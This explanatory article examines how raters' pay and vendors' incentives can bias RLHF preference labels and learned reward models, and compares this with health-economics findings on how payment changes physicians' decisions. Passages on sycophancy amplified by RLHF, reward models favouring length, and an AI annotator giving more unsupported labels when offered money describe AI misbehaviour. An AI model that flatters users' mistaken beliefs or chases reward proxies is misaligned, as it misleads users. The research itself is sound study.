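# How the pay of raters and the interests of their employers shape learned reward models

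## What is a reward model, and who is paid to teach it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good an AI system's response is. AI companies train reward models on human judgements and pay many of the people who make them. The companies then adjust an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, until it tends to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

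A language model first learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and a plausible continuation of a question can easily be an unhelpful answer. Training helpfulness directly would require a formula for it, which nobody has, but people can recognise a helpful answer when they see one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Asking a person to score every response during training would not work, though. According to *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, people struggle to put consistent numbers on behaviour, and training needs far more scores than they could affordably supply. So people judge a sample of responses, and the reward model scores the rest.

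An early and influential case was InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) recounts that OpenAI took prompts customers had sent to an earlier model, GPT-3, and had about 40 people rate responses to them. It hired the raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which sells labelled data. OpenAI used their ratings to train a reward model, which took a prompt and a response and output a number.

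### One label, from prompt to assistant

This training uses preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose. Companies publish little about how they collect these labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of one of the better-documented collections, from the chipmaker Nvidia.

For each label in their dataset, Wang and colleagues took a prompt from a public collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. They gave it to two different language models from a pool of 17, and three to five raters independently compared the responses. Each rater chose one of six scores, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Raters could also declare both responses invalid, and they had to justify their choice in a sentence or two. They could search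 the web but could not ask an AI model for help.

Wang and colleagues filtered and averaged the verdicts before recording them in the dataset. They discarded any item on which at least one rater had called both responses invalid. For the rest, they kept the three verdicts closest to one another, dropped the item if those three differed by more than two points, and rounded the average to a whole number. If five raters gave 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, for example, the dataset would omit the last two verdicts and record a 2, meaning the second response is better. Items whose average rounded to zero stayed in the published data but were not used to train the reward model. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions produced the 40,476 items that remained after filtering.

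To build the reward model, the team took an existing language model with 70 billion parameters and added a layer that turns its reading of a whole response into a single score. The labels contain no scores, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of responses A and B, then

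P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If the gap is 1, the chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response is 73%, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 7 and 6.

Training uses the formula in reverse, working from choices to scores. The computer starts with poor scores, calculates how probable they make each choice in the dataset, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices more probable. If raters choose one kind of response over another 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores differ by about 1. The reward therefore summarizes how often raters chose each kind of response over another, whatever their reasons.

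Wang and colleagues then used the finished reward model to train an assistant. The assistant wrote responses to prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. No rater took part in this stage. The reward model scored the new responses based on patterns in tens of thousands of past choices by raters. After training, the assistant's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

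Those regularities can include things the buyer of the labels asked for. Nvidia told raters of computer code to consider whether it had enough explanatory comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on the code labels then picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding comparisons in JudgeBench, a test where only correctness counts and random guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions explain the poor result. This is reasonable, but they did not test it by collecting labels under different instructions.

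Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains the assistant on the same preference labels, so any flaw in the labels still matters.

### Who pays whom

Four parties usually stand behind a label: the user of the assistant, the AI company, a vendor that organises the labelling, and the rater.

Users pay the AI company through subscriptions or usage charges, and they want a useful assistant in return. Their conversations can also become training prompts, and some users click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers, normally without pay. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as saying that the sources of training data for its Claude 4 models included labelling services, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their data.

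The AI company buys labels from the vendor in bulk. In Lambert's account, the two sides sign a contract and agree on long written instructions, then the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones, and they hope the labels will be improving their model by the fourth or fifth week.

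The vendor recruits, manages and pays the raters. For the Nvidia dataset, Scale AI did this for the general, scientific and coding items, and a company called Translated did it for the items in languages other than English. Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for tasks that include preference selection, and that its contracts set standards for how the platforms treat those workers. According to the technology site dev.ua, Business Insider reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was buying comparisons of computer code from the data company Snorkel AI, and that freelance software engineers on the project said they received $280 per task.

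The chain can be longer than this. CWA, an American communications workers' union, describes data work passing through long series of suppliers and online platforms, and gives the example of a man who rates search results for Google but works for the vendor Telus. The chain can also involve many people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many of the exchanges were open-ended conversations, so there must be fewer preference labels than exchanges.

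The Nvidia data offer weak evidence that the vendor supplying the raters may affect their verdicts. Scale AI's raters tended to give firm verdicts, with scores peaking near −2 and 2, while scores from Translated's raters clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to commit to a preference, or that the multilingual prompts given to Translated's raters may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Because the vendor and the language changed together, the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

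### Principals, agents and forms of pay

In arrangements like these, economists call the party that pays for work the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent knows more than the principal about how the work was done. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to serve their own interest when the principal cannot see what they do. In reinforcement learning, "agent" instead means the system that learns to act. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that this is one of several words the two fields use with different meanings.

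*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this vocabulary to preference labels. In its model, the AI company is the principal and the rater is the agent. The rater weighs the pay against the effort of labelling carefully, and the company weighs the value of careful labels against what it pays for them. The company cannot easily tell whether a rater was careful, because a rater who reads both responses closely and one who picks at random each submit a single choice. Checking the choice against an expert's helps less than one might expect, because two careful people can honestly prefer different responses. Liu and colleagues do not assume that raters have bad intentions; tiredness and lack of expertise also produce poor labels.

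The formal model leaves out vendors, but its terms easily extend to them. A vendor is the AI company's agent and the raters' principal. It may know much more than the AI company about how its raters work, but less than the raters do.

Physicians are in a comparable position. A patient, an insurer or a public health service pays for care, but the physician usually knows best whether a test or operation was necessary. Health systems have tried several ways to pay for judgements that the payer cannot easily check, and some resemble the ways vendors pay raters.

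| Form of pay | What the payer pays for | How the payee can earn more |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Each item a rater completes | Complete more items |
| Hourly pay | Each hour a rater works | Work more hours |
| Bonus | Meeting a target, such as passing a quality check, on top of base pay | Meet the target |
| Fee-for-service | Each service a physician provides | Provide more services |
| Capitation | Each patient in a physician's care, whatever the physician provides | Take on more patients, or spend less on each |
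| Salary | A period of employment | In the short run, very little |

The $280 for the task is a piece rate. An engineer who finishes in 40 minutes earns the equivalent of $420 an hour, and one who takes 90 minutes earns about $187. Fee-for-service has the same structure, since the physician's income also rises with the number of services. Hourly pay is closer to a salary. Capitation has no obvious counterpart among raters. The closest may be a vendor on a fixed-price contract, which keeps whatever it does not spend on labour, though contracts differ.

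### Labels as reports and labels as work

Reward models are usually trained on the assumption, spelled out by Liu and colleagues, that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 73% of people would prefer response A, there is a 73% chance that the label is A. They remark that the field has relied on this assumption largely without noticing it. The Bradley-Terry formula includes the two responses but not the rater's wage, the time allowed for the task or the vendor's idea of a good verdict.

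People are also paid to produce labels. Lambert observes that professional workforces now produce the data behind the most popular models, and lists "how the context of their workplace informs it" as an open question. Kaufmann and colleagues note that crowd workers are motivated mainly by money, whereas researchers who label data for their own model may simply want the model to be good. In 2023, they knew of no RLHF study that directly examined how motivation affects label quality.

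In an early experiment with language models, the researchers who wanted the labels and the paid freelancers from Scale AI who supplied them agreed on only 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summary task. Pay need not explain the gap, since the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small subset of the tasks, and the freelancers may have read the instructions differently or had different tastes.

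The way raters and their employers earn money may affect what a model learns to reward. The direct test would be to pay comparable groups of raters in different ways, train a reward model on each group's labels and compare the results. No such experiment appears to be public. But health economists have spent decades measuring how the form of payment affects physicians' decisions, and their findings are useful here to the extent that rating a response for money resembles treating a patient for money.

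## How can a payment end up inside a learned reward?

A rater's pay can affect a reward model in two ways. It can make choosing one answer more profitable than choosing the other, or it can be the same for both and change how much thought the rater gives them. Either can change which responses the reward model scores highly, even if nobody intends it.

The effect is easiest to follow in log-odds. If an event has probability P, its log-odds are log(P / (1 − P)). This is 0 when P is 50%, about 0.4 at 60% and about 1 at 73%, and it is negative below 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a rater chooses response 1 over response 2 equal the difference between their rewards, r(1) − r(2).

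*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions about raters that produce this formula. Every response has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value plus their own error, and picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between a rater's two errors follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, independently from one comparison to the next, then the share of raters choosing response 1 exactly matches the formula. These errors explain why 40% of raters might choose the worse response. They vary from rater to rater and favour neither response, whereas a payment rule that applies to every rater pushes them all towards the same side.

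### Pay that depends on the answer

Suppose a vendor pays raters a dollar for each label its reviewers accept and nothing for each label they reject. A rater compares two answers. Response 1 is short and slightly better, and response 2 is long. The rater has noticed that reviewers like answers that look thorough, and expects a 70% chance of acceptance for choosing response 1 and 90% for choosing response 2. So choosing response 1 earns 70 cents on average, and choosing response 2 earns 90 cents.

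A simple model of the rater's choice is

log-odds of choosing response 1 = β(q₁ − q₂) + λ(m₁ − m₂)

Here q is the quality that a careful rater would see in a response, and m is the money the rater expects for choosing it. The number β measures how strongly choices follow quality, and λ measures how strongly they follow money. If careful raters who ignored money would choose response 1 in 60% of comparisons, the quality term is 0.4. If λ is 3 per dollar, an extra dollar for choosing a response would raise the chance of choosing it from 50% to 95%. When raters expect 20 cents less for choosing response 1 than for choosing response 2, the money term is 3 × (−0.20) = −0.6. The log-odds then add up to −0.2, and raters choose response 1 only 45% of the time.

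Training then turns such choices into scores. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, the best fit makes the reward gap for every pair equal to β(q₁ − q₂) + λ(m₁ − m₂). The scores that achieve this are

r = βq + λm + a constant for each prompt

The 20 cents has therefore affected the learned reward. The reward model has no information about the vendor's payment rule, but it gives higher scores to whatever features of the text made a response profitable to choose, in this case length.

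The constant is harmless because, as Rawat explains, comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. By that standard, the size of β doesn't matter either, as long as it is positive. The money term matters when it favors the worse response by enough to outweigh the difference in quality, which takes less money when the responses are close in quality. In the example, any pay difference above about 13 cents reverses the order. If careful raters would choose the better response 80% of the time, reversing the order would take about 46 cents.

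If both choices pay the same, m₁ equals m₂ and the money term cancels, however high or low the pay. The $280 that software engineers reportedly received for each comparison task would cancel, as long as neither the payment nor the offer of later work depended on which program they preferred. That condition is strict, because m includes everything a rater expects to gain from a choice, such as a bonus, a better-paid project or keeping the job.

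Even when pay depends on which response a rater chooses, the reward model may not learn the preference that was paid for. Suppose raters earned more for choosing whichever response appeared on the left of the screen, and the software placed responses at random. The labels would contain less information about quality, but a reward model that takes only the text as input could not learn to prefer the left, because the bonus would favour no particular kind of text.

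A payment may also depend on the two responses in a way that no individual scores can reproduce, and then the learned reward fits the raters' choices only approximately. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the closest published parallel to the argument about pay, addresses this complication for sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The paper considers pairs in which one response agrees with the mistake and the other corrects it, and averages the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response. If a Bradley-Terry model can match the raters' choices exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average if and only if this average is positive. If the match is approximate, a positive average still guarantees that the learned reward favours agreement on average, provided it is large enough relative to the errors.

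Because the average is over log-odds, a few lopsided results can outweigh many narrow ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one 55% of the time on nine pairs and 5% of the time on a tenth. The agreeing response wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average is negative, so the reward favours correction. An incentive that reverses many close pairs may therefore change the average reward less than the number of reversed pairs would suggest.

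Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set. The agreeing responses received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. We would expect this if raters' habits had entered the reward, but the experiment did not trace the reward models back to their labels or examine pay.

### Pay that affects only effort

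A flat piece rate rewards neither answer over the other, but a rater who spends half as long on each item earns twice as much an hour. Liu and colleagues describe the result with a single number, the careful-labelling rate η (the Greek letter eta). With probability η the rater considers the item and chooses according to their own preference. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. If careful judgements favour the better response with probability p, its share of the labels is

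ηp + (1 − η) × ½

If η = 0.7 and the better response in a pair would win 60% of careful judgements, its share of the labels is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%. If it would win 80% of careful judgements, its share is 71%. Coin flips pull every share towards 50% but never past it, so the better response still wins as long as η is above zero. But the reward gap shrinks, from 0.41 to 0.28 on the first pair and from 1.39 to 0.90 on the second.

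Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, represent low effort by multiplying every reward gap by the same fraction, rather than with a coin. With a fraction of 0.7, the 60% pair again comes out at 57% and the 80% pair at about 73%, so the better response keeps its lead here too.

A rater in a hurry has another option, which is to pick the longer response. This takes no more effort than flipping a coin and looks less careless. Let s be the probability that such a shortcut picks the better response. The better response's share of the labels becomes

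ηp + (1 − η)s

If s is 50%, the shortcut is equivalent to a coin flip. But suppose the buyer collects labels on prompts that call for brief answers, and the better response is the longer one only 10% of the time. The 60% pair now gives 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so the worse response wins. The 80% pair gives 59%, so the better response still wins, but narrowly.

| Better response's share of careful judgements | Its share if the rater flips a coin on 30% of items | Its share if the rater uses the shortcut on 30% of items |
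|---|---|---|
| 60% (reward gap 0.41) | 57% (0.28) | 45% (−0.20) |
| 80% (reward gap 1.39) | 71% (0.90) | 59% (0.36) |

With these values of η and s, the order reverses on every pair where the better response would win less than about 67% of careful judgements. To keep the 60% pair in the right order, raters would have to consider more than 80% of the items. Contracts that tie pay to checks are meant to produce that kind of increase in η.

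The 45% is an average over pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. The better response is longer in one pair in ten, and in those pairs it wins 72% of the labels. When it is shorter, it wins 42%. A reward model that can recognise both quality and length can match these two figures exactly by giving a response 0.31 for being the better of the two and 0.63 for being the longer, which makes length worth about twice as much as quality. The flat piece rate has therefore added the same kind of extra term to the reward as a bonus for choosing long answers would.

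A shortcut can also make the labels look better. If the better response were longer 90% of the time, it would win 69% of the labels on the 60% pair, more than if every rater were careful. But the reward model would still learn to reward length, and the harm would appear later, on prompts where a short answer is best.

It is hard to measure how much raters rely on length, because good answers are often longer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs of different quality and found that human raters preferred the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. The better outputs also tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the worse output to be the longer of the two and asked returning raters to judge again. They estimated that about 66% of the better outputs' original advantage above chance was associated with length. The researchers caution that this is not necessarily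 a bias, since length and quality may be inherently connected. A careful rater could prefer a longer answer for its additional content. Length and preference can therefore be closely linked in real labels, but the estimate does not show how much of the link comes from haste.

### More raters do not remove a shared incentive

Collecting several labels for each item deals well with individual errors. If raters flip coins on 30% of items, a single rater chooses the better response on the 60% pair 57% of the time, but a majority of 101 raters chooses it about 92% of the time.

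The same procedure increases the errors caused by a shared shortcut. When the better response is the shorter one, a single rater using the shortcut on 30% of items chooses the better response 42% of the time. A majority of 101 such raters chooses it only about 5% of the time. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of what raters choose under the incentive, not of which response is better.

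*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about stress. They suppose that a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose working conditions shift their choices by δ. The overall share of labels favoring one response then moves by f × δ, however many labels there are. If 20% of labels shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap moves from 0 to about 0.12. That gap is small on one pair, but it could recur on every pair of the same kind, and training an assistant to seek high rewards can enlarge it.

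Shared conditions can also reduce how much information a workforce provides. In another example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, they provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. This correlation does not change the average shift of f × δ, but it makes the shift harder to estimate. Both calculations use illustrative numbers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the size of the effect in real RLHF systems is still unmeasured. The same arithmetic applies to pay, because raters at the same vendor often face the same rules about acceptance and bonuses.

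### Why labels alone cannot separate quality from money

The short response in the earlier example won 45% of the labels. This figure has at least three possible explanations. Raters may be careful and honest, and mildly prefer the long response. They may think the short response is better but expect 20 cents more for choosing the long one. Or they may consider only 70% of items and pick the longer response on most of the rest. Training on these labels would produce the same reward model in all three cases, although in two of them it would score the worse response higher.

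The labels can't separate βq from λm because only their sum affects the choices. Adding any amount to the first term and subtracting it from the second leaves every predicted label the same. The careful-labelling rate, η, has a similar problem. If raters choose an answer 57% of the time, careful raters might choose it 60% of the time with η at 0.7, or 80% of the time with η at about 0.23.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not work out which reward function and planner produced that behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with a person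 who perfectly pursues whatever the behaviour achieves, with one who wants nothing and acts by rote, and with one who wants the opposite and always chooses badly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because these strange explanations are among the simplest.

Despite this result, people infer one another's wishes every day by making assumptions about how wishes lead to actions. Inferring raters' wishes requires such assumptions too. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states that if one knows separately how a person departs from rationality, one can deduce their preferences from their behaviour. For paid raters, that would mean measuring λ and η by some means other than the ordinary labels.

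Some raters care more about money than others, but this difference is not enough to separate the effect of pay from quality in their ratings. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows why in the case of Community Notes, the system on the social network X that uses volunteers' ratings to decide which fact-checking notes to display. In the paper's model, a rating equals the note's quality plus the rater's political leaning multiplied by the note's leaning. In its example, note A has quality 0.8 and leans left (−1), note B has quality 0.6 and leans right (+1), and the raters' leanings are −0.5, 0 and 2. Moving the zero point so that a rater at 1 counts as neutral leaves every rating the same, but note A's quality becomes −0.2 and note B's becomes 1.6, which puts note B far ahead.

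Their algebra also applies to pay if λ replaces a rater's political leaning and the money attached to a choice replaces a note's leaning. Ratings alone do not show which rater is unaffected by money. The problem is likely to be worse for pay than for politics. Gamba and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, the standard method recovers the right order of quality if the raters are neutral on average. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters can balance one another, but few people prefer to earn less, so the average λ is probably above zero.

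### What would separate them

One solution is to vary the pay while holding the items fixed. Suppose a buyer randomly divides raters into two groups and shows both the same pair. Choosing the long response earns an expected 20 cents more in the first group, as before, while choosing the short one earns 20 cents more in the second. With the numbers used above, the short response gets 45% of the labels in the first group and 73% in the second, which gives log-odds of −0.2 and 1.0. The money term has opposite signs in the two groups, so it cancels when they are averaged. The average is therefore the quality term, 0.4, which corresponds to 60% of the labels. Half the difference between the groups is the money term, 0.6, and dividing it by 20 cents gives λ = 3 per dollar.

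Reversing the bonus, rather than comparing a bonus with flat pay, gives both groups the same amount at stake, so one has less reason to work harder than the other. Random assignment is also essential. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats reward modelling as a problem of cause and effect. One of its conditions is that no unobserved factor influences both what people are shown and how they respond, and it questions whether ordinary preference data meet such conditions. If the better-paid project also attracted more experienced raters, a simple comparison would mix the effect of money with that of experience.

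*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) held the items fixed and changed only the instructions given to an AI annotator. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked to label people's occupations from passages that did not contain enough evidence, so the correct response was "cannot tell". When a sentence offering money for giving an answer was added to the instructions, the rate of unsupported labels for public figures, measured against a control group of invented people, rose from 17.0% to 29.3%. When the added sentence instead threatened to remove annotators for low accuracy, the rate rose to 25.7%, even though the threat sounded like a demand for care. Since nothing else changed, the added sentence must have caused the increase in each case. But the annotator was a language model that received no money, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence of how human raters would respond.

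The other solution is to include items with checked answers, which vendors call gold questions when they hide them among ordinary items. Suppose the correct answer is obvious to anyone who reads both responses, and η is again 0.7. A rater who flips a coin on the other 30% of items will be right 85% of the time, whether the correct response is long or short. A rater who picks the longer response on the other 30% will always be right when the correct response is longer, but only 70% of the time when it is shorter. So gold questions with both long and short correct answers can reveal how often a rater is careful and what the rater does otherwise. If every correct answer were long, the rater who falls back on length would get a perfect score.

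For items with no correct answer, Liu and colleagues propose showing a rater the same pair twice and checking whether the two labels agree. This check has a similar weakness. It detects raters who choose at random, but it misses a rater who always picks the longer response, because that rater's two labels will always agree.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a good golden question should have a highly certain answer and look like an ordinary item. These requirements conflict in preference data, where the most consequential distortions occur on close calls. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often have no correct answer. A buyer can measure η on the clear items but can only assume that it is the same on the unclear ones.

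Research on reward models unrelated to pay uses similar reasoning and also finds the remedy in a different kind of data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a reward model that learns both the average reward of each response and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, but comparisons combined with labels that grade individual responses against two fixed standards can.

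### Where the formulas are too simple

The model so far gives every rater the same λ. If λ varies, its average can be a poor guide to the learned reward. Suppose most raters ignore money, and a few always choose the better-paid response. On the 60% pair, where the worse response pays more, the order reverses once those few make up more than a sixth of the workforce. Raising their λ from 100 to 1,000 per dollar would increase the average tenfold but barely change this threshold.

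Using a single η for all raters and items is also a simplification. It does little harm if careless raters flip coins, because only the average matters when careful and careless raters have similar preferences. But it could suggest that a vendor need only find and dismiss its bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found no separate groups of good and bad raters in the PluriHarms dataset. Raters' inconsistency varied continuously, and most raters were more consistent than chance. Care may also vary between items. If raters hurry over long technical answers, those answers will have the least reliable labels.

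The two routes can operate together. A rater who expects reviewers to favour long answers has less reason to read either response, so the same payment rule can both bias the rater's choice and lower η.

Perhaps the most serious simplification is the assumption that pay does not change the rater's idea of quality. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters' preferences depend on what they believe. For example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and one who expects mistakes may not. In a study with human participants, simple priming changed people's beliefs about an AI system's abilities, and their preferences changed significantly. The paper did not study pay, but months of having labels accepted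 or rejected might also shape raters' beliefs. A rater who has come to believe this way that long answers are better would choose them even after the bonus ended, so an experiment that reversed the bonus would measure this acquired taste as part of q.

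## How far does payment change what physicians decide?

In the formula for raters, λ is how strongly choices follow money, and it has to be measured. Health economists have measured this for physicians, using insurers' records and laboratory experiments. They find that payment changes many medical decisions, and changes them most when the patient's needs are open to judgement. The direction of the change can be hard to predict, because cutting a fee sometimes leads to more treatment.

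### A physician who cares about money and patients

*Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986) models a physician who decides how much care a patient receives and who values both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit from that care. Later researchers replaced the hospital's profit with the physician's own income, which leaves the reasoning much the same.

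Let q be the number of services the patient receives. The patient's benefit, measured in dollars, rises with q at first but eventually falls, because treatment takes up time and carries risks such as infection. Write b(q) for the benefit of one more service, p for what the payer pays for it, and c for what it costs to provide. The physician treats a dollar of benefit to the patient as worth α (alpha) dollars of income, so α does the job that β/λ did for raters. The physician adds services until one more would bring no further gain:

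αb(q) + p − c = 0

Suppose b(q) = 100 − 20q and each service costs $40. A fully insured patient would benefit most from five services. Once the cost is counted, the best number is three, because any further service is worth less to the patient than it costs. The physician's choice depends on the form of payment and on α.

| Payment for each service | Services if α = 1 | Services if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
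| Nothing (capitation) | 3 | 1 |
| Its exact cost, $40 | 5 | 5 |
| A fee of $60 | 6 | 7 |

Under capitation, each additional service costs $40 and earns nothing, so a physician who gives the patient half weight provides only one. With a $60 fee, each service earns a $20 profit, and the same physician provides seven, two more than is good for the patient. Ellis and McGuire call a physician with α = 1 a "perfect agent" but think α is more likely to be between 0 and 1. In that range, fee-for-service produces too much care and capitation too little, and a smaller α makes both errors worse.

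The formula also predicts which decisions will respond most to a change in fees. In the example, each additional service is worth $20 less to the patient than the one before. If α is 0.5, raising the fee by $10 adds one service. If each additional service were instead worth $200 less, the same rise would add only a tenth of a service. Fees should therefore matter more for treatments that offer a modest benefit to many people than for treatments that some patients clearly need and others clearly do not.

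The size of the capitation payment does not appear in the formula, so if α is constant, cutting the payment makes the physician poorer but does not change the treatment. But α may fall when income falls, because a physician who has lost money may value the next dollar more.

### Medicare redraws its map

A change in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, allowed a national test of how payment affects physicians' decisions. Medicare sets its fee for a service by multiplying a national rate, a score for the resources the service needs, and an adjustment for local costs. In 1997 it merged the 210 areas used for the local adjustment into 89. Wisconsin's eight areas, for example, became one. Fees generally rose in rural places and fell in cities, for reasons largely unrelated to local patients' needs or physicians' behavior.

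Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, followed a 5% sample of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. In their main sample, the merger raised fees in 1,202 counties, by an average of 1.8%, and lowered them in 258, by an average of 1.5%. They compared these counties with one another and with similar counties where fees had not changed, and allowed urban and rural areas to follow different trends. Before the merger, the amount of care had not been growing faster in the areas where fees were about to rise.

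On average, a 2% rise in fees led to 3% more care. For each 1% rise in fees, care increased by only 0.8% in the first two years, then by 2.0% in the next two and about 1.5% from 2001 to 2005. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate for 2001 to 2005 has a standard error of 0.88, so on its own it is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the estimate for the middle period is. Giving more weight to counties with more patients raises the long-run estimate to 2.7%.

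A 3% response to a 2% change in fees overstates how strongly physicians respond to changes in their earnings, because fees also cover expenses such as staff and equipment. Medicare attributes about 40% of the cost of a typical service to the physician's work. If the other costs stay the same, a 1% rise in the fee raises the physician's net earnings by about 2.5%. The long-run response is therefore about 1.5% for each 1% change in the fee, but only about 0.6% for each 1% change in net earnings.

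The kinds of care that increased were consistent with the model. Relatively elective services, such as cataract surgery, colonoscopy and joint replacement, made up a third of all care but about two-thirds of the response. In the medium and long run, they increased by around 4% for each 1% rise in fees. Dialysis and cancer procedures responded little. Clemens and Gottlieb point out that once surgeons have repaired every broken hip, further hip repairs have no benefit.

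Almost all the increase in care came from more intensive services, meaning those that Medicare gives a higher resource score. The numbers of patients and of services per patient hardly changed. Physicians also seem to have changed what their practices could offer. Non-radiologists performed only 13% of MRI scans but accounted for most of the increase in scanning. A scanner costs a lot to buy but little to use, so higher fees give a practice a reason to buy one and then keep it busy. Such purchases may help explain why the response took several years.

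Among 475,834 people with lower back pain, higher fees led to more office visits and physical therapy, which are unlikely to do harm. Clemens and Gottlieb detected no effect on spinal injections or surgery, which carry real risks. Physicians may have held back because of those risks, but the estimates are too imprecise to prove that the response was smaller. Risk did not always deter physicians, though. Among patients with heart disease, the use of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon, increased by about 3% for each 1% rise in fees. Its use depends heavily on judgement, and experts disagree about its risks.

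The additional care had little measurable effect on health. Among roughly 800,000 heart patients, a 1% rise in fees increased care by about 0.9% and reduced the chance of dying within four years by about 0.06 percentage points. The standard error was 0.04 points, so the true effect could be zero or a substantial benefit. Hospital admissions for heart attacks rose slightly. Insurance claims don't record pain or mobility, so the additional care could have helped or harmed patients in ways the study could not detect.

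### When a pay cut produces more treatment

Medicare used to pay oncologists much more for chemotherapy drugs than the drugs cost them. In January 2005 it began paying the average sales price plus 6%, which lowered the ratio of payment to cost for the drugs oncologists billed to Medicare from 1.22 in 2004 to 1.06. Some people feared that physicians would stop offering chemotherapy in their offices.

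Jacobson, Earle and colleagues (2010), in *How Medicare's Payment Cuts For Cancer Chemotherapy Drugs Changed Patterns Of Treatment*, found instead that chemotherapy became more common after the cuts. Among more than 222,000 patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer, the share who received chemotherapy within a month of diagnosis rose from 16.5% before the cuts to 18.9% afterwards. Almost all the increase took place in physicians' offices. Two of the researchers summarised the study in an essay for NIHCM, a health care foundation.

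Physicians shifted towards the more profitable drug. Medicare's payment for a monthly dose of paclitaxel fell from $2,272 to $225, and the share of chemotherapy patients who received it fell from 30.0% to 26.2%. The payment for docetaxel fell only from $2,732 to $2,506, and its share of patients rose from 9.2% to 9.7%. Because the new margin was a fixed percentage, physicians earned more on the more expensive drug. A physician who bought at the average price would make about $142 on a dose of docetaxel and $13 on a dose of paclitaxel.

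The essay explains the two results with a standard distinction in economics. When a service becomes less profitable, physicians have a reason to replace it with something else (the substitution effect). They also lose income and may do more work to recover it (the income effect). Chemotherapy for Medicare patients provided so much of the typical oncologist's income that the income effect was stronger overall. No single drug provided that much, so the substitution effect was stronger in the choice between drugs.

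Comparing patients before and after a single date could also capture the effects of other changes. Another drug, carboplatin, had lost its patent shortly before, which probably kept it unusually profitable for some months. But nearly two-thirds of the increase in chemotherapy was among patients who did not receive carboplatin. Jacobson, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Physician Agency and Competition*, add that the increase was larger in states where profit margins fell further, as one would expect if the payment cut caused it. They also find that the additional treatment improved survival, so care that a physician provides for the money can still benefit the patient.

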